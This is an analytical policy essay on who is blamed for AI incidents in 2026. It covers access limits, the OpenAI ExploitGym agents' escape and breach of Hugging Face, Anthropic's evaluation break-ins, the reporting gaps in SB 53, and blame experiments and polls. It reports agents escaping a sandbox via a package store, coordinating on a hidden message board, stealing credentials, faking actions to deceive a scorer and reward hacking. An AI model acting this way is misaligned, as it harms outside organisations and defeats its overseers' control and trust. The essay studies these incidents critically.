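OpenAI warns that its safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work. But these limits need not cost the developer much, because it can sell restricted functions to vetted customers and use the income to help pay for the next model. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

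OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on protections against criminals and against unauthorised actions by the model. Its two-week pause in some training, however, came after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, with no malicious user involved. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the access limits.

### Evidence of added help

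Critics who blame a crime on a model's capability need to compare the model with the alternatives. Suppose researchers give groups of 100 amateurs a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Two people succeed in the group using a search engine and existing software, and 30 succeed in the group using a new model. The new model adds 28 successes over the search engine and software, but only three if 27 people succeed with an older model that anyone can download. In that case, restricting access to the new model would do little good. Researchers should test experts separately. If 90 out of 100 experts succeed without the model and 93 succeed with it, it probably helps them mainly by saving time.

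None of the published accounts of these crimes includes such a test. For GTG-1002, experienced security testers would have to attempt a similar campaign against practice systems with and without Claude. Florida's prosecutors could run a test more easily because they have the chat logs. They could check how much of each answer a search engine would have given on the same day, although that would miss any help from the conversation as a whole, such as encouragement.

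OpenAI's tests of Astra are stronger evidence about capability than any of the crimes. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws, and it found and exploited two previously unknown ones. These results came from the model with Daybreak Blue access. They are a good reason to restrict the function, but they do not show how much the ordinary version would help a criminal.

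Even proof that a model gives criminals a lot of added help would first support limiting access to it. To justify a limit on training, critics would also have to show that criminals could get around the access limit, for example by stealing the model's weights, and that even rare failures would do intolerable harm. Anderljung and Hazell set a similar condition for restricting capabilities.

Florida's September motion against OpenAI relied on more than crimes by users. Besides the Hugging Face attack, it cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for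 the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI has a commercial interest in industry-wide policies, but an order against it alone would leave a criminal free to use a rival's model.

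## Agents acting against instructions, 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that Florida cited in its motion looked at first like another case of malicious use. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the model behind the attack could have been either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model without restrictions. Either would have meant a human attacker, and Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement. The law professor Klonick (2026) writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that Hugging Face suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but didn't say so in the announcement.

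Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that OpenAI meant to have no internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from a store inside OpenAI's research network, and that store could reach the internet.

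Agents had begun misusing the store during training in May. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, one agent left a note there on 12 May asking others for a file it needed, and more agents soon left notes. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store. Around that time a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and some of the internet access.

After a security alert on 27 June, staff found an ExploitGym run using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and investigators then found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, removed the shared password and rebuilt the system, which also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

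By the next day the agents had created a new message board and were back on the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the attack and locked the agents out. OpenAI still didn't know that it was responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the next day they realised that the agents had carried out the attack.

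Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Limiting access is the natural remedy for malicious use, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the company's requests. It used an open-weight model instead.

### Why the agents attacked

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and found a different motive. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved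 used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many agents had tasks they could not solve in the permitted way. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag, the secret code that counts as the answer to a task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag by a forbidden route, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

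OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed without attacking anybody.

The agents did something much worse than copy an answer because they believed there was a stricter check. Better protection of the answers might have stopped them if they had needed the answers. Stricter grading alone could make similar behaviour more likely, unless training also teaches agents to stop.

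Many agents recognised that the attack was not permitted. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but continued because the attack might help with the goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in.

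A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the transcripts, in which the agents show little interest in damage for its own sake. This is only partly reassuring, because they still broke into another company's systems.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | Main evidence | Rule it supports |
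|---|---|---|
| The models were too capable to contain | They exploited unknown flaws at two technology companies | A training limit |
| Training had rewarded success by forbidden means | Such behaviour increased during training | Checks on behaviour during training, and a duty to stop a run that fails them |
| OpenAI isolated and watched the test carelessly | Staff had seen warning signs since May | Security and monitoring standards for internal use |
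| The test was badly designed | Agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Standards for dangerous tests |

All four explanations can be true, since the attack would probably not have happened if the models had been weaker, their training better, their isolation tighter or their tasks solvable. The explanations conflict mainly when people use them to argue about what the law should do next.

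The case for a training limit is that a less capable model would probably have stayed in its sandbox. OpenAI warned in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon have similar abilities. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, responded to the break-in by renewing his call for an international ban on developing it.

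But much of the agents' power came from how OpenAI ran them. It launched tens of thousands at once and let some work for days. METR thinks that together they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. A regulator could limit the number of agents in a dangerous test without limiting the model's training.

After the attack, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software it gives to customers could reduce models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. These safeguards might not have been enough, because it took only one agent to start the message board. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack a system they were supposed to leave alone, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to 10.

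In one training task described in OpenAI's own investigation, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. It says only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what happened in July. METR did not investigate the training.

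The training problem was partly a security problem. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the original board and the route to the internet were open. Poor isolation in May gave the model a chance to learn behaviour that it repeated in July.

If this explanation is right, a regulator might require developers to interrupt training when a model starts earning rewards through break-ins. This limit on training could end once the developer had corrected the problem. OpenAI paused some training after the attack and now plans to set thresholds for intervening in future runs.

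The evidence is strongest for carelessness, because it consists of dated events that OpenAI has admitted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI had disabled filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities, which is reasonable only inside a secure environment.

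OpenAI had also left these tests out of its system for monitoring models' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company expanded and improved its monitoring after studying the attack. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is harder to excuse.

OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the sandbox and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. But a company that builds a test for finding unknown flaws should expect its models to find some. OpenAI also says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Other employees did know about it, so the problem was poor communication inside the company more than a lack of warning.

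OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of all the tasks may be impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI gave some agents very large budgets to work on such tasks, and it had not trained the agents well enough to recognise a broken task and stop.

Better tests would help, but impossible tasks are common outside laboratories. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to break through the package store because it couldn't open the linked files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet. The contractor at the fictional bank also asked for something impossible, since the dormant accounts held far less than he wanted.

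### An apology that doubled as advertising

In its first account, OpenAI emphasised how capable the models were. It called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and described models going to extreme lengths to solve a problem. It also invited defenders to apply for access to its models, and Hugging Face joined the access programme.

Klonick argues that the apology "doubles as an advertisement". A company sounds more impressive when it says its model was too powerful for its sandbox than when it says it built a poor one, especially if it is preparing to go public. She complains that critics who repeat the frightening version also help to market the product, a pattern the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". She does not claim that OpenAI staged the attack.

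Klonick thinks this account leads Congress towards the wrong laws. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House proposed requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. These measures all treat OpenAI as an ordinary company that took too little care.

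She is right about the choice of emphasis, and the missed warnings revealed in the August reports strengthened her argument. But she goes too far in concluding that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The agents had to find and combine several flaws, some of them new. OpenAI's account was also commercially risky, because regulators who believe a model is too powerful to contain may stop the company from training the next one. By late August, OpenAI was publicly discussing rewards for cheating and its own slow response, which were unlikely to help it promote its models.

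### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) presents the break-ins mainly as integration failures.

The tests used an environment run by Irregular, which creates security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, so it treated real computers as part of the exercise. It broke into them with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

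Irregular had part of a deployer's role because it supplied the setting in which the model ran. Anthropic said that either company could have checked the connection or monitored the tests better, and that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Amazon was less generous when it explained its outages, attributing the error to its engineers.

Still, the misunderstanding explains some of the behaviour better than the rest. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then realised that the company was real and stopped. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real but carried on, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

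In the third case, Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious software package on a public website. It reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

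Anthropic concludes that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that connects a model to its tools. That seems fair for the model that stopped, but too lenient an account of Opus 4.7's behaviour. Anthropic also notes that it found its incidents itself, whereas Hugging Face was first to detect the attack in OpenAI's case. But Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after its own earliest incident, and the affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

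These cases weaken the argument that only extreme capability makes agents dangerous. Claude escaped through an internet connection that was already open, so it didn't need an unknown flaw. A limit on training stronger models would leave existing ones able to do the same. Anthropic's newest model was the only one that stopped, but three incidents outside a controlled experiment are too few to show that newer models behave better.

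### The reporting gap in SB 53

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under California's SB 53. The law defines four categories of "critical safety incident", and the attack may fit none of them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that three of the categories require actual harm.

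One covers the theft or alteration of a model's weights, and another covers loss of control over a model, but both apply only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

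When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. This makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. However, the fakes were small trials, and the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. Lawyers could dispute whether deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer.

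The condition about tests is arguably met, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking within set limits, not deception or attacks on real companies. Arnold and Llerena consider the increased risk the hardest part to prove. OpenAI may since have helped the case for reporting by calling the attack a "warning shot" and saying that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents, both in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

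New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so they have the same gap. Even when a report is mandatory, these laws require little more than the date and a short description, far less than OpenAI disclosed voluntarily.

The law's larger weakness is its treatment of near misses. Agents reached the internet in May and took control of the package store in June, but neither incident caused an injury that would have required a report. On 26 May, some agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the company's site, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. An earlier report might have warned Hugging Face, if OpenAI's staff had understood what they were seeing.

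Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of events that would change what the government or the public knows about AI risks, including unexpected abilities and failed safeguards. They want the rules to cover models that developers use only internally. This would let regulators learn from an incident before anyone gets hurt, but officials would have to define clearly which events companies must report.

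### One company in every role

In the invented bank example, the developer, the bank and the contractor could all blame one another. In the July attack, OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, because it had trained the models, connected them to their tools and given them their tasks.

Other parties had made the attack easier, but none of them had launched the agents. The package store's software had unknown flaws, some Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials, and Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses. ExploitGym included impossible tasks. Hugging Face's weak security does not explain why OpenAI's software exploited it.

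There was no outside user to blame, so the debate turned to which of OpenAI's decisions mattered most. OpenAI is at fault in all four explanations, but they would have very different effects on its next model. For example, a politician who blames the model can call for a halt to training, while one who blames the sandbox can let training continue in a better one.

Hugging Face, the victim, did little in public to settle who was to blame. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had acted autonomously. By contrast, the families who sued over chatbots had accused OpenAI of specific failures and sought evidence to prove them.

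Hugging Face's own record of more than 17,000 events helped confirm the connection to OpenAI. That record could show what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' full reasoning, the training records and the history of earlier warnings, so the outside review depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The three researchers spent six days at the company, took no payment and said that staff answered their questions openly.

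OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, except where the report noted it, these removals did not affect its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI had investigated. The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of the evidence, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They warned that its analysis could contain errors or deliberate deception that they had missed.

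Outsiders have consequently tested the account of the agents' motives more thoroughly than the accounts of OpenAI's training and security, which could be more damaging to the company. They did correct the first story about stolen answers, whereas the investigators of Chernobyl had much less chance to correct the first account of that disaster in 1986. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants developers to record such cases systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. METR still needs an AI developer's invitation to investigate, which the NTSB did not need from Uber after the crash in Tempe.

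## Experiments on whom people blame

Most voters will judge an AI disaster from a short news account rather than an outside investigation, and jurors will judge it from what the lawyers on each side show them. Psychologists have begun to study how people assign blame from such accounts by having them read brief stories about AI accidents and varying the details.

### How people choose among causes

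Most disasters have several causes, but in ordinary conversation people pick out one or two. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews earlier research on how people choose. They tend to pick the cause closest to the harm. If a boy throws a firework that his cousin bought, they mostly blame the boy. That tendency nearly disappears if the later person did nothing wrong and the earlier one broke a rule. People are also more likely to pick a deliberate human act than a natural event as the cause, and they blame someone more for harm that the person intended or could have foreseen.

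When an AI agent is involved, these tendencies lead people to blame different parties. At the invented bank, the agent was closest to the loss and broke the bank's rules, but the contractor was the human who wanted the money. Earlier experiments with cars don't show which tendency is stronger. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

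### One bank robbery in several versions

Carro and Lagnado's story is close to the invented bank theft. A widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank and causes millions of dollars in losses after a user called Henry Brown asks it to "generate money quickly", without mentioning crime. British and American participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the loss, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. A participant could therefore give both of them 90.

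In the first study, 50 people rated the AI 80.4 on average for causality and Brown 42.2. For blame, the scores were 78.4 and 45. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of the responses mentioned intent or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned breaking a norm.

The second study used about 160 new participants and three versions of the story. In one, Brown ordered the AI to break into the bank. His causality score rose to 82 and the AI's fell to 62.2, although the AI still did all the hacking. In another, the AI chose the method, as in the first study, and again scored higher than Brown (79.5 to 50.9). In the last, Brown told the AI only that he had political plans and wanted to fund a campaign. The AI then decided on its own that money would bring it influence, and robbed the bank.

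A later study added the company that had developed the AI. The average blame scores were:

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| User orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
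| AI chooses to hack, and the developer had not tested it enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Blame depended most on who had decided to commit the crime. Whether the AI had also set its own goal made almost no difference. The version in which it did most resembles the rogue AI of public debate, yet Brown still scored 49 there for a remark about his ambitions. He was the only human in the story apart from the victims, and participants may have wanted a person to blame.

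The developer scored about 80 in both versions that included it, although it was the party furthest from the theft. When Brown had ordered the hacking, participants blamed him as much as ever and the developer nearly as much. This counts against the getaway-car argument, at least as a prediction of public opinion, because people can think that a criminal is fully to blame and still be angry with the company that supplied him.

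Carro and Lagnado made the developer careless in both versions. In one, its tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and it released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had skipped tests that experts said could have predicted the failure. Neither version had a developer that tested thoroughly but was unlucky, so the scores reflect how people judge a reckless AI company and may not apply to a careful one. The bank is only a victim, and there is no separate deployer.

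Participants also rated how likely the theft would have been without each party. When Brown ordered the hacking and the story left out the developer, they put the chance of a theft without him at 24 out of 100, but they put it at 59 when the story included the developer's decision to release a dangerous product. This may be because they expected someone else to make the same request eventually. If so, they would consider banning one user a poor remedy, however much they blamed him.

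### Whether a developer takes blame from the user

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer to the story reduced blame on the user but not on the AI. When the AI chose to hack, the user's blame score fell from 50 to 36, while the AI's fell from 74 to 68, a drop that could be due to chance. They suggest that adding a human to the story affects judgments of the other humans but not of the AI.

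The data are too weak to support that conclusion. If including the developer had made no difference, a fall as large as the one in Brown's score would still have occurred by chance about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. A direct test found no significant difference between the fall in his score and the fall in the AI's. The stories also differed in other ways. For example, only the later one had Brown go shopping while the AI worked. When Brown had ordered the crime, including the developer did not reduce the blame he received.

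Carro and Lagnado's own final study suggests a simpler explanation. They divided the AI into a language model, which planned the theft, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, this division cut Brown's blame from 50 to 28, a larger fall than adding the developer had produced, even though it added no human to the story. An innocent user may look less important when there are more possible causes to consider. After a real disaster, a detailed account of the model, the agent software and the companies behind them would probably reduce the blame placed on an honest user.

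The tool scored 79 for blame and the model scored 70. Many commercial agents are built in a similar way, with one company supplying the model and another supplying the software that acts on its output. The result weakly suggests that people would blame the second company slightly more because its product takes the last step, but the story didn't link either part to a company.

### The same decision by a person and by an AI

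In another study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told Brown to make money quickly and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Brown a blame score of 94 for that decision, compared with 74 for the AI that made it in the earlier study. They gave the AI 26 for the vague instruction, compared with 50 for Brown when he gave it. In both roles, participants blamed the AI about 20 points less than the person.

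Brown scored 87 whether he ordered the hacking or carried it out on the AI's orders. The AI scored 57 when it gave the order. Carro and Lagnado explain these results by proposing that people think of an AI as having less freedom than a human. A person can refuse a criminal order, so obeying it shows that he shares the aim, while an AI seems to have been made to obey.

If that is right, public belief that an AI acts independently might help or hurt its developer. People who see the AI as a tool will blame whoever gave it orders, while those who think it chose the crime will blame the AI. Because an AI can't pay damages or go to prison, the second group will then have to decide which human should answer for the crime.

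### Mock jurors and the AI's share of fault

American juries have to decide which people or companies to blame, because an AI can't be a defendant. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents, all of which caused a loss of $100,000. In one, a restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server he shares with a neighbour and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds the server full and deletes old files, most of which belong to the neighbour's electronics shop. The neighbour had ignored two emails advising him to make backups.

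The researchers first taught participants a simplified legal test. A party was at fault if it had acted without reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. Participants then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company behind it. The researchers then told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In a final round, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money.

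In the first round, 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants started with the same division of fault, including 15% for the AI, but each then handled that share differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
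| Participant B, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

With the AI off the list, Participant A gave its whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B raised everyone else's share in proportion, dividing each by 0.85. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's.

If each defendant owes only its own share of the $100,000 and the user has no money, the victim collects $55,000 from the company under A's division, $47,000 under B's and $30,000 under C's. Under joint and several liability, the company could have to pay the user's share too, so the victim could collect $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000. The victim still couldn't recover the share of the blame that C assigned to the victim.

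Nguyen and colleagues call this movement of fault away from the company "blame leakage" and relate it to the moral crumple zone. By their broader measure, it occurred in 71 of the 97 cases (73%) in which a participant had blamed the AI. That measure is based on the assumption that the company should take on all of the AI's share, so B's answer counts as leakage. By the narrower measure, which includes only answers like C's that shift more fault to the victim or user than proportional scaling would, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 cases (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of whether people shift extra blame to victims and users when they can't blame the machine, and it suggests that most don't.

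Some participants shifted the blame to the company on principle. "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden," one wrote. Others blamed the victim heavily from the start. In the case of the deleted files, participants assigned the shopkeeper an average of 41% of the fault in the second round, though the researchers had written the story to make him look careless. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were suspicious of people who said they had been injured.

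Participants blamed the AI much less here than in the bank robbery, giving it some fault in only a quarter of their answers. None of the four stories had an AI decide to commit a crime, and participants had just learned a legal test that fits people and companies better than software. They also had to divide 100% of the fault, so any share they gave the AI left less for the others. Nearly 40% of answers blamed the AI in the two cases where the company's product had clearly contributed to the harm, compared with less than 16% in the other two.

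Participants mostly assigned more fault to parties that had a duty to prevent the harm and the means to do so. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties that had both contributed to the harm by accident. In 84% of the pairs, the party with the greater duty and ability to prevent the harm received at least as much fault as the other, compared with 58% when the researchers randomly shuffled the fault percentages. A developer that has promised safety and has a warning in its test results should therefore expect a jury to be inclined to blame it.

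The final round tested whether jurors would change their findings to get the victim paid, and few did. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the percentage at which a victim's compensation would jump or vanish. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to let him collect. The researchers conclude that joint and several liability for careless users and deployers of generative AI would be unlikely to make jurors invent fault in a rich company. The experiment is a fairly weak test of that conclusion, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell participants who could afford to pay, and a jury that knew the user was bankrupt might behave differently.

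The study also can't show how a jury would choose between a developer and a deployer, because the same company is both in every story. Even if a contract between the two settles who pays in the end, it won't determine which company the public is angry with.

### Human language for machines

Some critics think that writing about AI as if it were a person lets companies escape blame. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' views. Their 815 American participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI itself from most to least responsible for a series of harms. In one example, a customer arrives at a closed restaurant because its chatbot gave the wrong opening hours. Most participants then read seven or eight pages about AI and ranked the parties again for similar harms.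 Some read that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

When the researchers combined all four versions of the text, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like language on any of the three rankings. In a compatible result, Nguyen and colleagues found that participants who thought everyday AI systems were more capable of planning or feeling gave the AI at most slightly more fault.

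Hou and colleagues gave 97 of their 815 participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came to think worse of AI's effect on society and to doubt more that testing could make it safe, but they did not noticeably change how they ranked users or developers for blame. The data were about five times as likely if the articles had no effect on the ranking of users as if they had one, and about three times as likely for developers. The result for the AI's own ranking was inconclusive. Fear of AI can therefore grow without moving blame from the user to the developer. Similarly, Italians voted against nuclear power while experts still blamed the Soviet operators for Chernobyl.

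Words like "rogue" may still matter after a disaster, because the texts described AI in general, not an accident, and people read them only once. Hou and colleagues warn that repeated exposure could have a larger effect. Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of the story, and the user's blame score was between 37 and 65 points lower when the AI, not the user, chose the hacking. A company that wants to influence blame would probably gain more from a claim about who chose the harmful act than from its wording.

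### Polls after the Hugging Face attack

Two national polls in September 2026 asked Americans about harm from AI, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents tended to think that companies would not manage AI responsibly by themselves, and wanted companies and the government to manage it together.

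Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. Of these, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Most said federal officials should have a major role in setting safety standards. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but that change could be chance because the margin of error was 3 points (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Poll*).

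These answers are about who should prevent harm, and people may answer differently when asked about a particular disaster and culprit. Asking whether companies have done enough also directs attention to companies. The findings agree with the experiments on one point, which is that Carro and Lagnado's participants also held the developer responsible even when a criminal had given the orders.

The polls are more useful for testing the idea that each account of a disaster leads to its own remedy. In the CBS News poll, people's greater fear was malicious use, which would suggest limiting access, but respondents preferred to slow AI development. Very few wanted to stop it completely. In the Reuters poll, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Much of the public may want slower development whichever party it blames. But 69% of the Reuters respondents had followed the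 news that leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and some may have been agreeing with the companies.

### Testing a disaster

None of the experiments involved a disaster. The bank robbery cost millions of dollars, the jurors' cases cost $100,000 each, and nobody died in any of them. Participants read a paragraph or two that stated the facts as settled, but after a real event the companies would dispute them for months. All three research teams recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with a university degree. Most importantly for regulation, none of the teams asked participants which rules they would support after the accident they had just read about.

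An experiment using the invented bank could fill many of these gaps. Researchers would vary whether the user was a thief or an honest employee, whether the developer had tested the model properly, whether the bank had secured its password, and whether the harm was a $2 million loss at one bank or the collapse of twenty banks that used the same model. Two options for each detail make 16 versions, so 200 readers per version would require 3,200 people. Another group could first read a statement from one of the companies and then get the investigators' findings a week later, to test how long a wrong first account influences readers.

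Participants would then rate their support for an access limit, a deployment limit and a training limit, each with its main drawback stated, such as a year's delay to new medical uses of AI. Half should answer these questions before rating blame, because deciding who is to blame might lead people to favour the matching limit. If the thief's version raised support for identity checks and the honest employee's version raised support for a training limit, the results would fit Stone's theory. If support for a training limit depended only on how many banks had failed, the scale of the next disaster would matter more than the argument over who caused it.

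## Washington's response, October to December 2026

Politicians in Washington disagreed about how to respond to the break-ins. The Trump administration said existing law could make careless companies pay. Two senators wanted to extend the hacking laws to cover AI agents, and a group on the left wanted to pause the development of the most advanced models. By 1 December 2026 none of the resulting bills had become law.

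### The administration turns to existing law

In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump said the Justice Department should also intervene if models get out of control.

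Earlier in the year the administration had concentrated on users. A June executive order told the Justice Department to prioritise cases against bad actors who use AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The White House's March framework would have stopped states from penalising developers for other people's crimes. These positions are compatible if users are held responsible for crimes they ordered and developers for break-ins that nobody ordered. Relying on existing law is also easy for the administration, because it needs no votes in Congress and lets companies train and release what they like until somebody sues.

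On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House accord stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It also set out controls and audits that companies should adopt (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

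The administration took a harder tone on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It said it would not tolerate delay but did not specify a penalty. The legal basis for this duty was unclear. California's SB 53 does not cover many break-ins by agents, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would require reports nationwide.

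### Gaps in existing law

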